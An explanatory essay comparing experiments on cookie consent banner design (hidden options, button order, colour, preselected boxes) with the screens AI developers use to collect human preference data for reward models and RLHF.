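# What cookie consent banners teach about collecting human preferences to train AI

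## How websites record consent and how AI developers record preferences

A cookie consent banner asks visitors to a website for permission to store small files, called cookies, on their devices. Cookies let the site and its advertising partners recognise returning visitors and track what they read. Preference data are records of how people judge AI outputs, such as which of two answers they picked, what score they gave, or whether they pressed a thumbs-up button. Developers use these records to train chatbots and other AI systems.

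Websites and AI developers both try to learn what people want by showing them a screen and storing a click as the answer. Researchers have run controlled experiments on consent banners and found that the design of the screen changes the answer. They have studied the screens AI developers use to collect preferences much less. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the design of these screens more an art than a science and notes that there is little research on the effect of small changes to them.

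### What a cookie banner asks, and why

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that EU law treats people's devices, and the information on them, as part of their private sphere. Cookie banners exist because Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, *Confidentiality of the communications*, allows a website to store information on a visitor's device, or read what is already there, only if the visitor consents after receiving clear information about the purposes. Consent is not required for storage whose only purpose is to transmit a communication, or for storage strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. A website therefore needs no permission for a shopping basket or a login, but it does need permission for advertising trackers and for "fingerprinting", which identifies a device by its particular settings.

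The standard for consent comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Each adjective rules out some kinds of agreement, and the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the details. The Polish data protection authority, UODO, hosts the full text.

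Consent is not free if a person has no real choice or is worse off for refusing. The European Commission gives the example of an online film service that also asks customers about their political beliefs. Customers may think they must answer to get the films, which makes the consent "tied". A "cookie wall", which shuts out visitors who decline cookies, raises the same problem. The EU's data protection board addressed cookie walls in guidelines that the National Law Review reported on in May 2020.

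"Specific" means that consent to one purpose does not cover others. "Informed" means that the visitor knows at least who is collecting the data and why. "Unambiguous" requires a clear affirmative act, such as ticking a box. Under Article 7, *Conditions for consent*, the site must also keep evidence so that it can demonstrate that the visitor consented.

Many websites buy consent management platforms, which are code libraries that display the banner and handle the reply. In 2019 five vendors (QuantCast, OneTrust, TrustArc, Cookiebot and Crownpeak) had about 58% of the market. When a visitor arrives, the software checks the browser for an earlier choice. If it finds none, or the choice has expired, it shows the banner, records the response and sends it to advertising servers and to the automated auctions that sell ad space on the page.

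The notice usually has up to three layers. The first page describes the general purpose and offers "accept all" and, on some sites, "reject all". The second has a switch for each purpose, and the third lists every company that would receive the data. Nouwens and colleagues collected 680 such notices from popular British websites and judged that only 11.8% met the minimal requirements they had drawn from European law.

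Which options are visible, in what order, with what default, wording and effort: together these make up the choice architecture of a screen. Every screen has one, since a button has to go somewhere. A dark pattern is a choice architecture that steers people towards what the designer wants and away from what they would otherwise choose. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, and later researchers divided dark patterns into five types. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, looked for all five in the consent notices of 300 news outlets and magazines:

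- Nagging interrupts people repeatedly. The Norwegian broadcaster TV2 asked visitors who had opted out of tracking to reconsider.
- Obstruction makes an action harder than it needs to be, for instance by moving the refusal to a separate page behind a vague link.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays relevant information.
- Interface interference gives one option prominence over another, as with a highlighted "accept" button.
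- Forced action makes people do something to get access. The researchers put in this class notices that announced data collection and offered no choice.

Researchers who examined consent notices in July 2019 found at least one dark pattern in every notice, though they noted that they could not know what the designers intended. The definition of a dark pattern also depends on what people would otherwise have chosen, which cannot be determined from a screenshot. Finding out requires an experiment that shows different people different screens.

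### From a click to a trained model

The standard way to use preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects human judgements of its answers, and trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

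Suppose a language model writes two answers to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Answer A is short and recommends cold water. Answer B is longer, friendlier and recommends hot water, which would shrink the wool. A rater, a person who judges AI outputs on request, reads both and clicks A. The training record then contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

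The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two such scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.9, the formula gives a 38% chance that the rater clicks A. The rater did click A, so the training procedure measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. It then adjusts the model to reduce this number, which raises A's score and lowers B's.

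Fitting the scores to a single click would widen the gap between them without limit, but other records constrain it. If raters choose the answer like A in 75 of 100 similar comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. Scores of 1.2 and 0.1, for example, have this gap. The formula has no term for the screen layout, so if the layout produced some of those 75 clicks, its effect is included in the scores.

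In the last step, the language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the language model can drift toward odd text that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Lambert writes this penalty as β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

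The size of β strongly affects how much training amplifies a majority preference. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If a model was equally likely to write either answer before training, then with β = 1 it would write A three times for every B, the same ratio as among the raters. With β = 0.1 the ratio would be three to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1. Even a 55–45 split among raters would become about seven to one. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a small majority in the clicks can become a strong tendency in the model.

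### The screens, and who still answers them

AI developers ask for people's preferences in several ways, but most examples in the literature and in everyday products use one of four kinds of screen.

| Screen | What the person does | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | Picks the better of two answers | Whether both were good or both bad |
| Slider or graded scale | Marks a score, or how much better one answer is | What the person takes each point on the scale to mean |
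| Thumbs up or down | Reacts to a single answer, or ignores the buttons | The views of everyone who did not press |
| Accepted code suggestion | Keeps or dismisses code that an assistant proposes | Whether the code was right, or merely quick to accept |

AI developers commonly train on choices between two responses, often graded by strength of preference. One five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie, and reduced the answers to A or B before fitting the reward model. Some public sites, such as the model-comparison platform Arena, offer a tie button. When a programmer accepts a code suggestion, the AI developer infers a preference without asking for one, as it might from a closed tab or a repeated question.

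AI developers no longer rely only on human answers. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference record costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. In mathematics and programming, developers can often skip judgement and reward answers that pass an automatic check. For prompts with no checkable answer, a language model can grade the output against a written list of criteria. Models also now write most of the example answers used for training.

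Academic studies find that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still supply the ground truth for many evaluations. The mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. The claim about human data is somewhat doubtful. If a screen pushes most raters toward the same choice, the data are statistically biased, and collecting more clicks on the same screen will not remove that bias.

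### When a preference is genuine

We can only say that a screen distorted an answer if we have some idea of what the undistorted answer would be. For this comparison, a preference is genuine if it stays the same when the question is asked in equivalent ways, it rests on correct beliefs about the options, and the person endorses it on reflection.

The stability test has the most research behind it. Two ways of asking a question are equivalent if they differ only in their frame, a feature of the presentation that should not affect what the person wants, such as which answer appears on the left. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have worked hard on combining raters' answers but too little on checking whether those answers express preferences. They say that a genuine preference should, among other things, stay consistent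 over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict what the person does. They treat this as a matter of degree. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible as long as the variation does not depend on something like the order of the answers.

Stability is not enough to show that a choice reflects a preference. A visitor who wrongly believes that a site will not open unless she accepts cookies may accept them under every layout, today and next month. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is consistent but answers a different question from the one the developer had in mind. People must therefore also have correct beliefs about both the question and the options. The endorsement test covers the remaining cases, such as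 a user who reliably gives a thumbs-up to flattery, knows that it is flattery, and wishes the assistant would stop.

Legal consent only partly overlaps with this definition. The law covers how a site asks for consent and what it must disclose, but not what the visitor believes afterward or whether she would click the same button the next day. Her consent can therefore be legally valid without expressing a genuine preference.

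### Three differences between the two settings

A cookie banner asks visitors about their own preferences, which nobody else is well placed to correct, so a website can't check the answers for mistakes. Paid raters judge on behalf of others and are given written instructions, so an AI developer can check their answers against the instructions or the facts. It remains an open question, though, whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Users who give a response a thumbs up or down, or accept suggested code, are more like website visitors because they answer for themselves.

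Websites and AI developers also have different incentives. A site funded by advertising gains when visitors accept cookies and loses when they reject them, and Soe and colleagues point out that most news outlets depend on online advertising. A developer who shows a rater two answers usually has no stake in which one wins and wants an accurate record. Banner designers have had reason to look for the layouts that influence people most, so the effects measured on banners are probably larger than those an ordinary rating screen produces by accident. The difference in incentives is smaller where a company treats thumbs-up ratings or time spent in the app as a measure of success, because it then has a stake in how users respond.

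A preference record can affect more people than a consent record. A visitor's consent lets one site track that visitor for stated purposes, and the visitor can withdraw it. Developers use preference records to train a reward model, which then scores answers to prompts that no rater saw. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for RLHF. Raters' random mistakes make the scores less accurate without favouring one kind of answer. But if the rating screen's design biases every comparison in the same direction, the trained model will show that bias in conversations with people who never saw the screen.

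## Hidden options, extra clicks, order and colour

A designer can change a screen's layout without changing the wording of the question, by moving an option to another page, reordering the buttons, or making one button brighter than the rest. Order and colour are frames in the strict sense. Moving an option to another page is slightly different because choosing it then takes an extra click and a few seconds, and somebody who barely minds either way may reasonably decide not to bother.

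Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, measured the effect of all three changes on working websites.

### One week, six banners

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, and had them install a Chrome extension. On a participant's first visit to a website, the extension could show the researchers' own consent banner, replacing the site's banner if it had one. After the participant chose, the extension looked for the site's consent form and clicked the matching option. This didn't work on every site, because some have no such form, but participants knew from the start that the extension would try, so they had a reason to choose as they usually would. The main analysis included 563 of the 1,227 people who began the study.

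Participants in the study first visited 20 assigned websites, which ranged from Facebook and YouTube to sites with very few visitors. They then browsed as usual for a week with the extension running. To limit interruptions, it showed a banner at most once every 10 minutes to half of the participants and at most once every 60 minutes to the other half. It picked one of the six designs at random for each new site, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to different designs.

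Every banner had an X in the corner that closed it without a choice, and a "Cookie Settings" button that opened a list of six purposes, none of them ticked. From that list, a participant could accept or reject everything with about one more click. The obstruction in this experiment was therefore mild, because it added only one page and the labels weren't confusing.

The neutral banner listed settings, accept and reject, in that order and in the same colour. On the assigned sites, participants accepted all cookies on 65% of these banners, rejected them on 24% and closed the banner on 8%. In ordinary browsing, they accepted all cookies on 61%, rejected them on 14% and closed the banner on 22%. In both phases, they accepted only some purposes on the remaining 3%. These percentages count every banner that a participant answered or closed, so closing a banner lowers the consent rate even though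 the site may still set cookies.

The table shows the change in percentage points that each of the other five designs produced. Parentheses mark changes too small to distinguish from zero at the usual 5% level.

| Design | Accept, assigned sites | Reject, assigned sites | Close, assigned sites | Accept, ordinary browsing | Reject, ordinary browsing | Close, ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
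| "Reject" behind settings | +8.3 | −17.8 | +3.9 | +5.4 | −9.4 | (+1.9) |
| "Accept" behind settings | −46.4 | +19.3 | +23.3 | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | (+2.0) | (−0.7) | (−1.0) | +3.8 | (−0.1) | −4.1 |
| "Accept" on top, other buttons grey | +3.5 | (−1.7) | (−1.2) | +3.1 | (−1.6) | −2.0 |
| "Reject" on top | (+0.3) | (+1.4) | −1.2 | (+0.4) | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding an option had a large effect, while order and colour never changed acceptance by more than about four percentage points. When "accept" was already on top, greying out the other buttons had no detectable additional effect. In ordinary browsing, the extra acceptances from putting "accept" on top seem to have come mostly from people who would otherwise have closed the banner, rather than from people who would have refused.

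Hiding an option behind one extra page deterred roughly seven in ten of the people who would have picked it, whether it was "accept" or "reject". On the assigned sites, hiding "reject" removed 74% of rejections and hiding "accept" removed 71% of acceptances. In ordinary browsing the figures were about two-thirds and 70%. Hiding "accept" had a much larger effect in percentage points, mainly because more people wanted to accept in the first place.

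The design that hid "reject" also moved "accept" to the top, so Farronato and colleagues estimated the two effects separately in an appendix. On the assigned sites, hiding the button by itself cut rejections by 17.1 points. Full acceptance rose by 6.3 points, closing the banner by 4.9, and accepting only some purposes by 5.9. In ordinary browsing, hiding the button cut rejections by 9.3 points, and most of the people who would have rejected closed the banner without answering (6.0 points). Full acceptance rose by 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A website can still benefit when people close the banner, because most American sites treat that as permission.

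### What an extra click reveals about a preference

Opening the settings page took participants about four seconds longer than using a button on the first page. The neutral banner took 5.3 seconds on average on the assigned sites and 7.3 seconds in ordinary browsing, so the extra step increased the time by more than half. The researchers value time at the average American wage of $36 an hour, which makes four seconds worth about four cents.

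One interpretation is that most people's cookie preferences on any single site are worth less than four cents to them, so it makes sense for them to give up when acting on those preferences takes more effort. On this view, the hidden button revealed that the preference was weak and did not distort anything. Another interpretation is that many participants never realised that "Cookie Settings" led to the option they wanted, or did not stop to think about it. In that case, the click is poor evidence of how much they cared. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, and both are probably true of some people.

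Recorded consent choices are misleading if read as a plain statement of what people want. On the assigned sites, about 6% of people rejected cookies when the banner hid "reject", compared with 24% when the banner was neutral. Even if the 18-point difference came from people with weak preferences, those people still preferred to refuse.

The stability test for a genuine preference gives a similar result. On the neutral banner, 30.8% of participants varied their choices from site to site, compared with 68.9% across all six designs. Some of that rise is probably because each participant saw the neutral banner on only about one site in six and so had fewer chances to vary. But it fits the regression results, which show the same people answering differently when the layout changed.

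Acceptance also depended heavily on the participant, with a spread across people more than five times the spread across websites. Participants were about seven percentage points more likely to accept on a site they normally visited, a bigger effect than any change in order or colour. The layout effects were about the same on well-known sites as on obscure ones.

The people in the sample had agreed to install research software that watched their browsing, so they may have been more relaxed about tracking than other Americans. They also knew they were in a study. Farronato and colleagues dropped a small number of people who reported choosing according to what they thought the study was looking for, but others may have done so without reporting it.

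### Colour on real websites

Websites use colour a lot, even if it has little effect. In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) took screenshots of the landing pages of 2,579 websites in December 2024. They sorted the banners by whether they complied with European rules, then ran a computer-vision model that predicts which parts of an image draw the eye. On 38% of the compliant banners, the design made the "accept" button more eye-catching than the alternatives. Checking only for highlighted buttons would have found 27%, because size, placement and showing an option as a text link also affect what stands out.

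A site might use a weak method, such as changing the button order, for at least two reasons. European regulators have fined websites whose banners break the rules, and their guidance requires "reject" to sit next to "accept". A site that follows the guidance can no longer hide "reject" behind an extra click, which is the most effective method, so it may turn to a weaker one that is still legal. A small effect can also matter when a site has many visitors. If putting "accept" on top adds 3.8 percentage points, a site that shows a million banners gains 38,000 acceptances.

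Grossman and colleagues doubt that experiments can measure the effect of appearance well. They point to small samples and to participants who click "accept" out of habit. They also suspect that people share data more freely in a study because they trust the researchers to protect it. They note that an experiment usually tests one version of a design, such as a single shade of blue, while real sites use many.

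The first objections apply less to the Farronato experiment, which had hundreds of participants and passed their choices to real websites. The last one still applies, since the researchers tested one set of colours and one shape of banner. Two earlier experiments that they cite, by Christine Utz's group in 2019 and by Omar Vásquez Duque in 2024, also found very small effects from highlighting. That makes the result more credible for ordinary highlighting, but not for the extreme designs that Grossman and colleagues found, such as a refusal button in the corner or outside the banner. At some point a button becomes so hard to notice that it is effectively hidden, and then the much larger numbers for hidden options may apply. The computer-vision model measures what is likely to attract attention, not what people click, so it cannot be used to determine where that point is.

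### Why a smaller experiment found a larger effect

In addition to their survey of British websites, Nouwens and colleagues tested the eight most common consent notice designs on 40 participants, using a browser plugin they built to insert the notices into web pages. The designs differed in whether the notice was a banner at the edge of the page or a barrier that blocked it, whether the first page of the notice had an opt-out button, and how detailed the choices on that page were. Providing more controls on the first page lowered consent.

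Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Consent did not differ between banner and barrier notices. This fits the idea that looks matter less than effort, although a barrier also blocks the page.

The same kind of obstruction raised acceptance by only 8 points on Farronato's assigned sites and 5 points in ordinary browsing. The gap could have several causes.

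The most obvious difference is sample size. With 40 participants, a few people with unusual habits can change the average a lot, so the true effect in that setting could be well above or below 22 points. The Farronato estimates are based on 563 people and more than 23,000 choices.

Hiding the refusal option can only change the behaviour of people who would otherwise have refused, so its effect also depends on how many of them there are. In Farronato's ordinary browsing phase, refusals made up 14% of choices on the neutral banner, so even converting every refusal to acceptance could not have produced a 22-point rise. The participants in the smaller experiment probably refused more often when refusing was easy.

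Baseline consent varies widely between settings. Farronato and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which 77% to 83% of people accepted all cookies without any steering, compared with 61% to 65% in their own study. Consent to Apple's tracking prompt for phone apps is reportedly around 44%, although Apple words that prompt in a way that discourages sharing. Hiding the option to refuse will have a smaller effect, in percentage points, where nearly everyone accepts than where opinion is divided.

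Habit probably also shrinks the measured effect of hiding the refusal. People who have seen many banners with no real way to refuse may click "accept" before looking for anything else, whether or not the refusal is hidden, which raises acceptance on the neutral banner. Trust in the researchers would also raise acceptance there and shrink the measured effect. Americans see fewer consent banners than Europeans do, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

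The effect of hiding the "reject" button also depends on whether people can close the banner without choosing. Farronato's banners had an X, and in ordinary browsing most people whose "reject" button was hidden seem to have clicked the X instead. If a notice can't be closed, people must either accept or look for the option to refuse, so hiding the button should lead more people to accept and fewer to make no choice.

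For these reasons, no single number describes how much hiding an option affects consent. In both experiments, hiding an option changed consent in the same direction and mattered more than the notice's appearance.

### Tab and Shift+Tab

Hiding an option behind extra clicks, the obstruction that matters most on consent banners, has no direct equivalent on rating screens for AI outputs. These screens rarely hide an answer, and in a plain paired comparison choosing either one takes one click. Effort can still be unequal in smaller ways, most clearly with code suggestions.

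*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The extension shows two suggestions from different language models, one above the other, whereas ordinary coding assistants show one at a time. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. The system records an accepted suggestion as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months it collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who received free use of the models instead of payment.

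In an appendix, Chi and colleagues report that users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The extension ordered the two models' suggestions at random, so the top ones were no better on average than the bottom ones. If position and keystrokes had made no difference, users would have chosen the top suggestion about half the time.

The researchers considered whether users pressed Tab by reflex because it is the simpler keystroke. Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. The researchers took the 6-second median as a sign that the choice was not automatic.

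Six seconds may rule out a reflex, but it does not show that users compared the two suggestions. A programmer could read the top one for six seconds, decide that it will do, and press Tab without looking at the other. Another analysis in the same appendix supports this. When users chose the bottom suggestion, they took longer if the two pieces of code were similar, as expected if they were looking for the difference. Similarity did not affect the time they took to choose the top suggestion, and Chi and colleagues conclude that users did not do the extra deliberation in those cases.

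The 86% figure therefore has at least three possible causes. The top suggestion comes first in reading order, so a user may stop there. Accepting it takes one key instead of two. Programmers also already associate Tab with accepting a suggestion, so they may press it out of habit, regardless of effort. Copilot Arena always assigns Tab to the top suggestion, so its data cannot show how much each cause contributes.

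### What randomising positions can and cannot fix

Chi and colleagues randomise which model appears on top. With enough votes, each model is in the favoured position about half the time, so the advantage cancels out in the ranking. They also wait until both suggestions are ready before showing either, so that users don't see the faster model's suggestion first.

The votes still lose information, however. Suppose some users always take the top suggestion, and the rest compare the two fairly and choose the top one half of the time. For the top suggestion to get 86% of the votes, 72% of votes would have to come from the first group, because 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%.

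Suppose the 28% of users who compare suggestions prefer model X to model Y by 70 to 30. The 72% who always take the top suggestion give X half of their votes, since X is on top half of the time. Overall, X wins 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70%, or about 56% of the votes. X still ranks first, but a clear preference looks like a narrow one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between X and Y shrinks from 0.85 to about 0.22.

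Real users do not divide so neatly, and the true loss could be smaller. But the example shows why randomised votes are not the same as considered ones. Randomising turns a bias into noise. A leaderboard mostly needs more votes to compensate, but a reward model trained on those votes will also underestimate how strong people's preferences are.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models that grade code predict programmers' preferences, partly by comparing them with votes from Copilot Arena. They took the more drastic step of keeping only the votes in which the user had accepted the second suggestion, because a user who accepts the first may never have properly looked at the alternative. Someone who presses Shift+Tab to accept the second has at least passed over the easier option.

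At the 86–14 split that Chi and colleagues found, this rule discards about six in every seven votes. The remaining votes are also unrepresentative, because they will include many cases in which the top suggestion was plainly wrong and fewer in which it was slightly worse but good enough. They can show what programmers value when they pass over the top suggestion, but they are a poor guide to how strongly programmers prefer one suggestion to another in general.

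Some evidence suggests that the remaining votes are a clearer signal of preference. Mittal and colleagues had other people judge 30 of the same examples from each of three kinds of coding task. The majority of these judges agreed with the original user 83% of the time for code completion, 70% for chat answers about code, and 67% for edits to existing code. The researchers used the second-suggestion rule only for code completion. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and 30 examples per task is a small sample, so the rule may not explain the higher agreement.

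Mittal and colleagues also found that AI judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places, but this doesn't establish how order affects people. A preference dataset in which the left-hand answer wins half the time doesn't show that the raters were unbiased. If the publisher reassigned the sides after collecting the votes, the split would be 50–50 however biased the raters had been.

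### Answers shown one after the other

A cleaner test of order would make both answers equally easy to choose and ensure that raters take in both. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) came closer in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 exchanges between people and chatbots from an existing dataset and asked new raters to judge two answers to each. Some raters read the answers and others heard them spoken by a computer voice. The 94 people in the analysis each rated up to 20 pairs, scoring each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that did not display the number. They then picked a winner or declared a tie.

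The screen showed the two answers one after the other, and the researchers recorded which came first. In the audio version, raters had to play each answer to the end before they could replay it or skip around. Each answer had its own slider, so neither took more effort to favour.

Raters scored the answer shown second slightly higher, by an estimated 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). This estimate is for audio, the statistical model's reference category, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect was different for text. They call it a recency effect, an advantage for the most recent item.

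The effect of answer order is small on a 100-point scale. It is less than the average gap of three or four points between the scores of two answers that raters declared tied. Swapping the order moves the comparison by about twice the coefficient, or five points, because the advantage passes from one answer to the other. That could change the result of a close comparison but would rarely reverse a clear one.

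Close comparisons are common, though. Where the researchers report the rate of ties, raters declared one in roughly a third of comparisons. A screen that did not allow ties would force those raters to choose an option, and the order in which the options appear could then determine many of their choices.

The result also needs more testing. Broukhim and colleagues later ran five smaller versions of the audio task, with different voices and with the earlier conversation read aloud. Raters again slightly favoured the second answer in four versions, but they favoured the first in the other. These effects were smaller, and none was clearly different from zero. The researchers found no evidence that the effect varied between voices, but with 15 to 23 raters in each version, they would have missed all but a large difference.

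This is the opposite of the result in Copilot Arena, where the first suggestion won easily. The two results may be compatible. A programmer who wants to get on with work can stop at the first suggestion that looks right. A rater who has to score both answers can't stop early, and the second answer is fresher in memory when they set the sliders. If this is correct, whether people favour the first or the last answer depends on whether the screen lets them choose before they have looked at everything.

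### Is effort more important than appearance?

In the consent banner designs that researchers have tested, hiding an option affects choices much more than changing the order or colour of the options. Farronato and colleagues varied both in the same experiment, with the same people. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a three-to-one majority corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between two options. Among people who accepted or rejected everything, hiding "reject" shifted the gap by roughly 1.5 on the assigned sites and 1.2 in ordinary browsing. Hiding "accept" shifted it by 1.8 and 1.7. No change in order or colour shifted it by as much as 0.2.

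A hidden option can therefore do more to a preference score than a three-to-one majority of opinion.

On the same scale, the 86–14 split in Copilot Arena corresponds to a shift of 1.8, which is as large as the effect of hiding "accept". Pressing Shift is much less work than opening a settings page, so the keystroke alone probably does not explain the split. Reading a second piece of code and working out how it differs from the first may take more effort. If so, effort matters in both settings, but it includes all the work of considering an option as well as the click.

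The evidence is much weaker for preference data than for banners. Copilot Arena does not separate the effects of effort, position and habit. The experiment by Broukhim and colleagues holds effort roughly equal and finds a small order effect. This result fits the same pattern, but the experiment involved different people doing a different task. Neither study tested colour or button size.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the causes in Copilot Arena. The extension could assign Tab to the bottom suggestion for a random half of its users and change nothing else. If the top suggestion kept its lead, reading order would be the main cause. If the lead moved with the Tab key to the bottom suggestion, the cause would be either the ease of the keystroke or the habit of pressing Tab. Giving another group two unfamiliar keys of equal difficulty would help to distinguish ease from habit.

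## Preselected answers and what silence is taken to mean

A designer can fill in an answer before anyone responds, or decide in advance what no answer will mean. If a consent notice lists four purposes with all four boxes already ticked, a visitor who presses "Submit" without touching them has accepted all four. She submitted that answer, but the designer had filled it in. If she instead closes the notice with the X and the site sets its cookies anyway, the site has treated her silence as a yes.

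Preselected answers and the meaning assigned to silence are both defaults, and they often appear on the same screen, but they need different remedies. Unticking the boxes removes the preselected answer, but the site still needs a rule for people who close or ignore the notice.

### Ticked and unticked boxes on a German website

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested preselection on people who were trying to use a website. They worked with a German-language shopping site whose visitors mostly came from a search engine to read about a product. Between November 2018 and March 2019, the site showed each of 82,890 visitors one version of a consent notice and logged the response. The notices worked as described, so refusing cookies blocked them.

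In one of three experiments, the researchers varied the position of the notice for 14,135 visitors. Of those shown a box in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% responded, compared with 2.9% of those shown a small bar at the top of the page and 9.6% of those shown one at the bottom. The box probably drew more responses because it covered the text people had come to read. In another experiment, with 32,225 visitors, it made little difference whether the notice mentioned "cookies" or "your data", or whether it linked to the privacy policy.

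The remaining experiment tested preselection and highlighting, with about 36,500 visitors and nine versions of the notice. Four versions listed either types of cookies or the individual companies that set them, each with a checkbox. The boxes started either all ticked or all unticked, apart from a "necessary" category that visitors could not change. The table gives the results as a share of everyone who loaded the page, and each range covers the two kinds of list.

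| Boxes at the start | Device | Accepted everything | Refused everything | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unticked | Phone or tablet | 0.1% or less | 30–36% | 63–66% |
| Ticked | Phone or tablet | 30–33% | 6–8% | 60–61% |
| Unticked | Desktop | 0% | 12–16% | 84–86% |
| Ticked | Desktop | 9–12% | 6–9% | 82–83% |

Ticking the boxes in advance hardly changed the share of visitors who did nothing. On phones, a little over a third responded to the notice either way. Most of them seem to have pressed "Submit" without changing the boxes, so the same click counted as full consent if the boxes were ticked and as refusal if they weren't.

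Some notices listed types of cookies with tick boxes. Among visitors who either accepted or refused everything on these notices, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started unticked and 83.55% when they started ticked. This is a shift of about 8 on the Bradley–Terry scale, though the figure is imprecise because 0.16% is only two of 1,239 people. Hiding "accept" behind a settings page, the strongest obstruction that Farronato and colleagues tested, produced a shift of at most 1.8.

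Records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, show a similar gap. Across about three million decisions on 2,000 websites, 5.6% of people accepted when nothing was preselected and 98.8% when everything was. The websites chose their own settings rather than being assigned them, so those that ticked the boxes may have differed in other ways. Still, the similar gap makes it unlikely that the German result was peculiar to one shop.

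The unticked version doesn't reveal people's true preferences either. Its acceptance rate of almost zero partly reflects the default, just as the 84% rate does. When Utz and colleagues offered plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, 41–45% of mobile visitors and 20–21% of desktop visitors accepted. Many of them would presumably have been recorded as refusing if accepting had meant ticking several boxes. The researchers suggest that people who are fairly relaxed about cookies won't make an effort to enable them, and that a list of what the site does may put people off.

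### Why the same study supports two different claims

Researchers have cited this experiment as evidence that design has a large effect and that it has almost none. Both readings are defensible because the experiment tested preselection and highlighting, which had very different effects.

Highlighting had its clearest effect on a notice that offered only an "accept" option. On phones, acceptance was 39.2% when the option was a text link and 50.8% when it was a highlighted button. On desktops, the figures were 21.1% and 26.9%. Visitors could only accept or ignore this notice, so the highlighting may simply have made more of them see the option.

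When the notice had both an "accept" and a "decline" button, highlighting "accept" made little difference to the acceptance rate, which was 44.6% with highlighting and 41.0% without it on phones, and 20.1% with it and 20.9% without it on desktops.

Utz and colleagues also report that "nudging" overall was strongly associated with visitors' choices, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure pools highlighted buttons with pre-ticked boxes, so it greatly overstates the effect of colour highlighting alone.

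The percentages in the table also depend on who counts as a visitor. The researchers counted everyone whose page had fully loaded, even though about 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds. Many of those who "did nothing" may never have read the notice, so the rates could be quite different on a site where people stay longer.

### A button that selects everything

Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, asked people whether they knew what they had agreed to, which a website's log cannot show. In January 2019 they had computer science students at universities in Austria and Germany search for a flight on a mock website, and told them the study was about the experience of using such sites. The analysis included 150 students.

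A consent notice blocked the page until the student responded. The control version listed three purposes with unticked boxes and a button to confirm the selection. Another version added a bright yellow button labelled "Select all and confirm", which accepted all three purposes whatever the student had ticked.

With the yellow button, 54.0% of students accepted all three purposes and 32.0% accepted none, compared with 23.1% and 50.0% in the control group. Students who saw the yellow button were also less likely to recall their choice correctly (73.5%, compared with 90.0% of the control group).

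The students rated their regret on a five-point scale before and after the researchers reminded them what they had agreed to. Average regret rose from 2.30 to 2.69 in the yellow-button group and from 2.23 to 2.39 in the control group, where the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Machuletz and Böhme attribute the extra regret to the misleading button. But they tested each group's rise separately, and finding a clear rise in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups.

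A third version of the notice had the same yellow button but only one purpose. Across both versions with the button, 55 students pressed it, and 19 of them had already ticked at least one box. The button overrode the selection of anyone who had ticked one box out of three before pressing it.

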